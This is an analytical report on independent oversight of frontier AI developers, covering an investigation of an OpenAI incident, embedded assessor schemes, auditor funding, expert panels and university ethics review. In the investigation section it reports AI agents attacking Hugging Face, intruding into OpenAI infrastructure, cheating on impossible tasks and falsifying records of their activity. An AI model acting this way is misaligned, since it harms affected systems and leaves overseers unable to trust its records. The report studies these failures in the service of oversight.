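METR and Redwood Research had an unusually close look at OpenAI's July incident. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in their data.

They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

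1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last of these, which was useful because many of the test's tasks were impossible, and this led agents to look for ways to cheat. But the investigators reported little about what OpenAI had done to allow the agents' behaviour, because several questions that matter more for judging the company were out of scope. They did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its planned remedies would work. They also left out the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

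#### What they examined

The investigators had around 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

OpenAI selected the transcripts, so the investigators needed a way to tell whether it had left out important ones. They took a random sample of 100 messages, looked for the agent that had written each, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This shows how an auditor can check evidence without access to the underlying system. The check worked because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

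#### The limits they admitted

Most of the transcripts arrived only for the last two days, and many were millions of tokens long. Even if the three investigators had had all 1,300 from the start, they would have needed to read about 72 each per day:

1,300 ÷ (3 people × 6 days) ≈ 72

They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt says these agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis, but could not rule them out.

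There were smaller gaps as well. Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and at least 7% contained records the agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small tests, but more sophisticated ones would have been harder to detect.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. It removed some context on how it had trained the main model and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

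METR needs good relationships with AI companies, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledge in a footnote that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting this, but they are less independent than air-accident investigators, who don't need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash.

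### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems or staff. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such assessors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access".

The value of these promises would depend on the details. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating concerns. It suggested that assessors begin by examining how developers monitor their internal agents, what permissions and security controls apply to those agents, and whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that assessors try to verify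 or disprove specific claims by the developer.

In October, METR made its own proposal for studying how badly a developer's agents might behave. Ideally, its researchers would have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions, including the company's model training code and simulation tools.

#### Anthropic's scheme

Anthropic came close to this in October, when it gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR was then the only evaluator in the highest tier.

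Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison overstates the researchers' independence, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He would still rather have the scheme than not have it, but expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the scheme as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

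#### OpenAI's scheme

OpenAI announced its assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this.
- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
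- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended after training.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI find problems during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

Apollo has published the most complete terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces them. Apollo's terms are easiest to understand when compared with METR's terms at Anthropic.

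| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people, for four months |
| Systems | Internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves contacts in advance; Apollo can ask to speak to others |
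| Publication | Anthropic gave up the right to block it | Two reports; Apollo can use what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |

The difference matters most for staff. Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that part of the monitoring system failed for a week. If the engineer is not on the approved list and approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can talk substantively, so the engineer might well decide to say nothing. An Anthropic engineer who knew of a similar failure could tell METR directly.

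Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticised OpenAI's power to approve members of many of the assessment teams. It also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

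OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the company said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models most relevant to the claims they are checking.

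OpenAI has so far kept part of Altman's promise. Starting with a limited pilot is reasonable, and few companies have let outsiders see this much. But the September pledge was for access like an employee's, and employees don't normally need approval before talking to colleagues. Protecting secrets can't explain the whole difference, since Anthropic has similar secrets and gave METR much freer access to its staff.

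### The dismissals at OpenAI

How freely staff talk to assessors also depends on what they think will happen to them if they do. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

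According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over the way he had communicated with METR. He said the company did not tell him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. In an open letter, the three researchers said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

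OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also alleged a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. The company declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

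Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A researcher who cares about safety can still mishandle confidential material, and a company can use a real but minor violation as a pretext. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI did include METR in the November scheme, but with a narrower assessment than METR wanted. Whichever account is right, staff who don't know which conversations broke the rules may avoid all of them.

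California's SB 53 may not help in such a case, because an outside evaluator is neither a public authority nor a responsible manager. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing rules on what staff may share with assessors and letting someone outside the company hear appeals.

### When the examined company pays

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms when it audited Enron, an American energy company. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue that Andersen chose to ignore the problems because it did not want to upset a valuable client. They also warn about subtler conflicts of interest, such as assessors who own shares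 in AI companies or hope to work for them later.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already had a joint business group. Several evaluators signed an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Nothing suggests that Accenture has been lenient, but if it found a serious problem, it would risk a commercial relationship as well as the fee, much as Andersen did. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would face a similar conflict of interest.

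**Pooled funds.** Koivula and Tlaie would have AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose the assessors and pay them. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $100 billion would contribute:

0.05% × $100 billion = $50 million

The $400,000 worth of computing that METR and Redwood used at OpenAI would be less than 1% of that, so good assessments are evidently affordable. But contributions would be voluntary, so companies could threaten to leave if the fund chose assessors they considered too strict. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund and would have assessors switch to assessing a different company after a set period.

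A government could require AI companies to fund outside checks through a levy. American banks pay fees that fund the federal examiners who inspect them, and a bank can't withhold the money because it dislikes a finding. A levy would need legislation. The body that spent the money would also need protection from political pressure, because governments have their own interests in who sees a model, as the dispute over AISI shows.

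**Random assignment.** A regulator could also assign assessors to AI companies at random. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the improvement can't all be credited to random assignment. Frontier AI also has far fewer qualified assessors than Gujarat had pollution auditors, and a random choice among three or four organisations might select one that lacks the right skills.

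**The TÜV model.** After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of a group of private bodies that now inspect everything from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie admire the model because industry created inspectors without waiting for a law. But the customer usually pays the inspector, which creates a conflict of interest. In 2018 TÜV Süd's Brazilian subsidiary certified a mining dam as stable for its owner, Vale. The dam collapsed a few months later, killing about 270 people. AI inspectors would also lack an agreed test for models, like the one car inspectors have for cars.

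Assigning assessors at random and paying them from a compulsory fund would probably do most to remove the financial conflict. It would have changed little about the Hugging Face investigation, in which METR took no fee but still needed OpenAI's invitation and goodwill. Assessors also need a legal right to see the evidence. Illinois will give auditors that right in 2028, but will let each developer choose its own auditor. If the state also assigned the auditors, a developer could not keep them out or replace them with more agreeable ones.

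## What do universities contribute now?

Most outside evaluators need an AI company's permission to do their work, so experts who don't need it would be valuable, and universities are the obvious place to look for them. Tenure protects professors who criticise a company, and they can spend ten years on a question that a company might drop after a bad quarter. Universities employ lawyers, biologists and political scientists as well as computer scientists, and people may trust their findings more than a company's.

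### Who makes the case for universities

Most of the people who make this case work at universities themselves. Weuts, Billones and colleagues, in *White Paper for Universities on Navigating Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystems*, published by the Asia-Europe Foundation in 2025, call universities a "moral compass" and credit them with a "moral high ground" from which to resist outside pressure. They assert this more than they argue for it. They then describe four possible futures and what universities should do in each:

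- **AI progress stalls.** Universities write policies for their own use of AI and teach AI ethics.
- **AI keeps improving at its current pace** and spreads into policing, hiring and weapons. Universities look for bias and other flaws, and certify that developers collect data ethically.
- **AI approaches human intelligence.** Universities host international forums and assess whether AI agents pursue the aims people intend.
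- **AI surpasses human intelligence.** Universities help to create an international convention for monitoring AI.

Teaching and internal policies are worth having in all four futures. The more ambitious tasks are less convincing. The monitoring convention would attract members with incentives such as cheaper computing, which universities cannot supply. Weuts and colleagues also match their futures to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, but these measure how dangerous a model is, not how close it is to human intelligence. Anthropic first applied the third level in May 2025 because it could not rule out that a model would help someone make a weapon.

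*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) accepts that universities cannot compete with companies in building the most advanced AI. It argues that they should judge the quality of research, check whether others can reproduce it, and act as a counterweight to private interests. This narrower claim is more plausible because this work relies on skills that universities already have.

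Nearly 200 people from universities, government and industry met in Buffalo in June 2026. Their statement, *The Buffalo Statement for Public AI* (University at Buffalo, 2026), presents universities as places where competing interests can meet, and their research review committees as a possible model for governing AI. It also acknowledges that public trust in universities is low. Gallup found in 2025 that 42% of Americans had a lot of confidence in higher education, compared with 57% ten years earlier.

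Universities have also been slow to turn principles into practice. Two education researchers argue in *Why higher education cannot leave AI governance to industry* (Nanyang Technological University, 2025) that universities should lead on AI governance. But they concede that most universities' AI policies still consist largely of principles.

People who work at universities have a stake in this case, though that doesn't make it wrong. Better evidence would be a law, a company's decision or an official's action that would have been different without academic work.

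### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, which appeared in February. The British government commissioned it, according to IISD. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

The writers send early drafts to specialists, then a full draft to advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also comment. The writers decide which comments to accept, and no reviewer has a veto. The writing team's chair, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, has ultimate responsibility for the text.

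Universities deserve only part of the credit, since only 15 of the 34 people named as chair, lead writers, chapter leads or other writers list a university affiliation. Most of the others work at think tanks, non-profits and research institutes, and one is at Apollo Research. Academics make up a larger share of the senior advisers, with 17 of 24 at universities.

The 2026 edition concluded that AI had continued to improve, especially in mathematics, coding and working without supervision, but remained unreliable at some simple tasks. Safety testing before release had become harder because models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them. Safeguards had improved but still failed, so Bengio and colleagues favoured using several at once. They judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear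 way to regain it. OpenAI's agents did not meet that definition in July because the company could still shut them down.

The writers included only evidence published before December 2025, so that evidence was at least seven months old when those agents attacked Hugging Face. They had published an interim update in October 2025 because one report a year could not keep up, as they argued in an article quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

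It is hard to find a law or decision that resulted from either edition. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the second, which shows that governments want to be associated with it. But the United States is not listed among the countries that nominated advisers, although most of the leading developers are American. The report contains no policy recommendations, and Bengio told Transformer that slow progress in managing the risks leaves it to policymakers to act.

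### The UN's panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and may not cover military AI. The secretariat got no new budget, but donors can contribute if they do so publicly.

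More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Its members include people from companies and civil society as well as academics. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. UN officials do not review or approve the panel's findings.

The General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's AI panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach". Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Publishing these rules would take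 little effort and would help the panel earn trust.

The panel first met in March and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Its main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The United Nations announcement (2026) also describes almost the same "evidence dilemma" as the International AI Safety Report. Bengio led both efforts, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

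According to Mila, Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that the scientific data was now available and that leaders could no longer claim otherwise. Much of that data was already available in February. The panel's first full report is due in 2027, so it is too early to expect much effect.

### The EU's panel

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the AI Act (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most of them work in academia. At least 80% must come from the EU or the few countries closely tied to its market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The draft rules reported by Agence Europe barred members from working for a model provider or having a contract with one, and required the Commission to publish their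 declarations of interest. The UN only requires its panel members to disclose such ties.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, which means at least 31 of the 60. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* reproduces the wording that the Commission "may" then use its enforcement powers, so it can also decide not to act.

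Panel members can ask the Commission to request information from a provider when they need it for their work, and the Commission can appoint them to evaluate a model on its behalf. This could give academics access to a company's information and models without the company's invitation.

According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which companies lost control of their models. Four weeks later the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its detailed questions about such incidents. The meeting may have shaped those questions, but the Office already knew about the incidents, so the timing alone doesn't show that it did. No alert appears to have become public.

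### Is there an IPCC for AI?

People often compare these bodies with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | The chair leads a writing team; countries nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The European Commission | Scientists on its bureaus, mostly from governments' nominations |
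| Who approves the findings? | The chair and writers | The panel | The panel, by majority for an alert | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| How often does it report? | Yearly, with interim updates | Yearly, with optional briefs | Whenever it has advice or an alert | A full assessment every five to seven years |
| What can it make anyone do? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, but an alert can lead the AI Office to investigate | Nothing |

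Line-by-line approval is slow and sometimes weakens the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence about the climate cannot easily dispute it at the next negotiation. The AI assessments skip this process, so they can appear much sooner, but governments haven't committed themselves to the findings. The United States, for example, can ignore both AI reports without contradicting anything it has signed.

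Climate scientists also collect their own evidence. Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in Hawaii in 1958, and other scientists could check his results with their own instruments. Much of the best evidence about frontier AI, however, belongs to a few companies, which decide how much of it to share.

The UN panel differs most from the IPCC in how governments use its findings. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the IPCC what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C. The IPCC reported in 2018 that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050, and many governments then adopted that date as a target. No AI treaty relies on the UN panel's findings in this way, so the panel resembles the IPCC in its task and its caution about policy, but not yet in its influence. The EU's panel is much less like the IPCC, but it may matter sooner because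 it advises an office that can issue fines.

### California's expert report

The clearest example of academics influencing an AI law comes from California. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three people to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and released its final report in June.

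By then, state senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53. The original bill contained whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, but no duty to publish a safety framework. In July he added the transparency and reporting rules, which his office said were based on the working group's recommendations. Comparing the report with the bill before and after June gives a fair idea of the report's influence.

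| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 requires | Was it in the bill before the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices and tests | Large developers publish a framework and a summary of their risk assessments | No |
| A system for reporting harmful incidents | Developers must report critical incidents, and the public can report them too | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Protection for staff whose jobs involve critical risks | Yes |
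| Outside assessment, with legal protection for researchers who test models | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators; researchers get no protection | No |
| Thresholds that do not rely on compute alone and can change | Compute combined with revenue, reviewed each year | No |

The report's influence on the first two is well supported, because the sponsor changed his bill within weeks and named the report as the reason. That influence has also spread to other states. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and Illinois built on the same model. The working group had much less success on outside assessment.

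But the working group invented few of these rules. The vetoed SB 1047 already included safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and audits. The group probably contributed most by identifying a set of rules the governor could accept and giving him expert support for signing them. That is a considerable achievement, though more political than the term "scientific advice" implies.

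The report was also partly a view from inside the industry. Li had founded the AI company World Labs and had publicly opposed SB 1047. She knew the technology far better than most legislators, but readers who wanted disinterested academic advice had reason to ask how much her company stood to gain or lose.

Academics had an even more direct role in Europe. Most of the 13 experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice were academics, including Bengio. The same people often work on several of these documents. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, helped lead the drafting of both the California report and part of the European Code, and he is in the writing group of the International AI Safety Report. This overlap helps good ideas spread between governments, but it also means that a mistake shared by a few dozen people could end up in several laws at once.

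### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Bommasani also helps run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford produce with colleagues at other universities. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover how the company built the model (including its data, labour and computing power), the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it after release.

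For the December 2025 edition, the researchers scored 13 companies. Some companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers compiled the information for the rest. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people used their models and with what effects.

| Edition | Companies | Average score |
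|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 |

The averages are not strictly comparable. In 2025 the researchers introduced new indicators, scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and no longer included some of the more open developers from 2024. These changes explain part of the drop, but not all of it, because companies such as Meta and Mistral also scored far lower than before.

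The 2024 edition offers unusually good evidence that companies disclosed information because academics asked for it and were about to publish a score. The researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Those disclosures accounted for most of the apparent improvement since 2023.

The effect did not last. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle in 2025. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. IBM does have a reason, since it sells to large businesses that may care where a model's data came from. Scoring companies can therefore get them to answer a few questions, but probably not to reveal anything valuable.

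The index has also supported the case for legislation. California's working group used it as evidence that companies disclosed too little voluntarily. It is unclear how much this mattered to legislators, because they had many other reasons to want transparency.

Regulators can use the index to see what they don't know about a model, but they still need someone to judge the answers. Like other scorecards based on disclosure, it can't show how safe a company is.

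### Unofficial diplomacy

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists, mainly from China and the West, to discuss extreme risks. Participants have included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Meetings took place near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. Because the participants do not represent their governments, they can discuss a concession without committing anyone to it.

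In Beijing they agreed on five "red lines". No AI system should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
2. take actions that unduly increase its power;
3. substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
4. be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

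OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has probably crossed the fourth, since it met the company's own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The scientists did not say what should happen once it was crossed, beyond calling for better governance and research.

The scientists became more specific in Venice, where they proposed agreements on emergency preparedness and a global effort to verify safety claims. In Shanghai they called for developers to demonstrate a model's safety before deploying it. Governments and companies have since moved in this direction, but there is little evidence that the dialogues caused this. The Seoul commitments came two months after the Beijing meeting and also relied on thresholds, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already published thresholds in 2023. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI later used the term "red lines" in their model framework, which suggests a connection but does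 not prove it.

The dialogues have more clearly helped the scientists work together. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, another participant from Tsinghua, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference published its assessment of frontier AI, led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. They recommend setting capability thresholds in advance and testing for dangerous abilities before deployment when the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Staff from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also contributed. The assessment is not binding, but it is useful evidence that a British academic and Chinese companies can agree on such a text.

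The Pugwash conferences, which brought together Soviet and Western scientists from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons, are some reason for patience with the current AI dialogues. Historians later found evidence that such contacts had helped persuade Soviet leaders that missile defences could make nuclear war more likely, an idea behind the 1972 treaty that limited those defences. An outsider could hardly have traced that influence at the time. The AI dialogues may also have influence that outsiders can't yet trace, but they would look the same from outside if they had none.

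### Training people

Universities may contribute most through the people they train, but that contribution is among the hardest to measure. American degree statistics have a category for artificial intelligence but none for AI safety or AI policy. A lawyer who writes AI regulations may never have taken a course on AI, and a safety researcher may have a degree in physics.

There are better figures for AI doctorates. Surveys of North American universities by the Computing Research Association show where new AI PhDs found jobs:

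| Year | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 41% | 42% |
| 2022 | 71% | 20% |

In 2021 fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government, so universities supply far more expertise to AI companies than to regulators. Some graduates work on safety inside the companies, but the surveys don't record how many.

Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research. His total depends on which organisations count as safety organisations, and it probably leaves out many academics. It also doesn't show how people entered the field.

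People can also enter AI safety research through programmes outside universities. MATS, a non-profit programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, reports that about 80% of its alumni work in the field. But many applicants already wanted such a career, and some would have found one without the programme, so the figure doesn't show how much difference MATS made. The same would be true of a university course with a similar record.

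Individual careers provide some evidence that academic centres supply people to government. According to the University of Cambridge, three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence joined the EU's scientific panel. These five make up one in twelve of the panel's experts.

Even a small number of graduates can matter because the public bodies are small. The Commission wants to add 38 people to the AI Office. A single master's programme could produce that many graduates in a year or two, if they had the right skills and wanted the jobs. Weuts and colleagues propose training for senior officials and managers, and a pool of scientists who can advise governments. They would measure success partly by participation and by how many universities teach AI governance. Knowing where the students were working five years later would be more useful, and universities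 could find out by asking them.

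## Could university ethics review be a model for AI development?

American universities have had to review the ethics of experiments on people since the 1970s, and their review boards can stop a study before it begins. A similar power could be useful in AI development, where nobody outside a company can normally stop a training run. But the boards get their power mainly from public research money, which frontier developers hardly depend on, and they look mainly for harm to the people who take part in a study.

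### How a review board works

An institutional review board is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Congress made such boards compulsory for much federally funded research in 1974. Two years earlier, the press had revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease.

The boards follow the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share. Under the version in the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board must have at least five members, including one from outside the sciences and one with no other tie to the institution.

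Researchers submit their plan before they start. The board checks that the risks to subjects are as low as possible and reasonable given the benefits, that subjects are chosen fairly, and that they will give informed consent. It can approve the plan, require changes or refuse. Once a study is running, the researchers must report unexpected problems and get permission for changes, and the board can suspend the work. University officials can cancel an approved study, but they can't approve one that the board has refused.

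The federal government enforces these decisions through funding. Researchers can't spend federal funds on a covered study until they meet the rule's requirements, and an agency can cut off support if the institution breaks them. The federal government pays for more than half of the research at American universities, so few universities would risk losing that support. The Food and Drug Administration also requires companies that test new drugs to get a review board's approval.

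### Why AI development escapes review

The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate, and frontier developers mostly train models with their own money. A private company can therefore escape review even when it experiments on people. In 2014 Facebook published a study in which it had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether emotions spread between them. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

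Most AI research doesn't involve human subjects. The rule defines a human subject as a living person whom researchers study by interacting with them or using their identifiable private information. Training a model on public web pages and testing it on mathematics problems would not normally count as human subjects research. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asks authors whether a review board approved their work. *CanViT* (2026), a paper on a computer vision model, answers that the question does not apply. That answer is probably correct, but the builders of a far more dangerous model could give it too.

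A human uplift trial would involve human subjects, so a board would make sure that they had consented and were safe. It would have much less to say about what happens if the results help somebody build a weapon, because under the Common Rule, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule gives effects on public policy as an example. The clause sensibly protects researchers from boards that dislike where their findings might lead, but Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* explains that people generally take it to exclude all risks to society.

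The clause excludes only harms that come from applying a study's findings. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did harm during OpenAI's experiment, before anyone had applied its findings, so the clause would not have stopped a board from considering the danger. The test was not reviewed because OpenAI is a private company and was testing software. SACHRP, a committee that advises the health department, has recommended that boards try to reduce risks to people who are not subjects of a study, but this helps only when a board reviews the study.

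Universities can choose to send more studies to their ethics review boards. The University of Washington widened its definition of human subjects research for AI work at its medical school from September 2025 (*Changes to When School of Medicine AI Research Requires IRB Review*, 2025). Federal agencies can also extend the Common Rule to other research they fund or regulate. Either step would reach a university laboratory with a federal grant but have little effect on a frontier developer.

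### Asilomar and the biosafety committees

Biologists have faced a similar problem. In 1974 leading researchers agreed to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the hazards. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume.

Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* describes the uneasy compromise that researchers reached at Asilomar. They would use bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, match the containment to the danger of each experiment, and not do some of the most dangerous experiments. Anthropic later modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels.

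The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations in 1976. Institutions that accepted NIH funding for recombinant DNA research had to set up local committees to oversee the work. These are now called institutional biosafety committees, and at least two of their members must come from outside the institution. An institution that accepts NIH funding for such research must also follow the guidelines in its privately funded projects.

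Several circumstances made this possible. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the leading scientists knew one another well enough to arrange a pause. The NIH paid for much of the work, so it could attach conditions. Hardly anyone had a product to protect, since Genentech, the first major company in the field, was founded only in 1976. Within a few years, most of the experiments also turned out to be safer than people had feared, and the NIH relaxed its rules.

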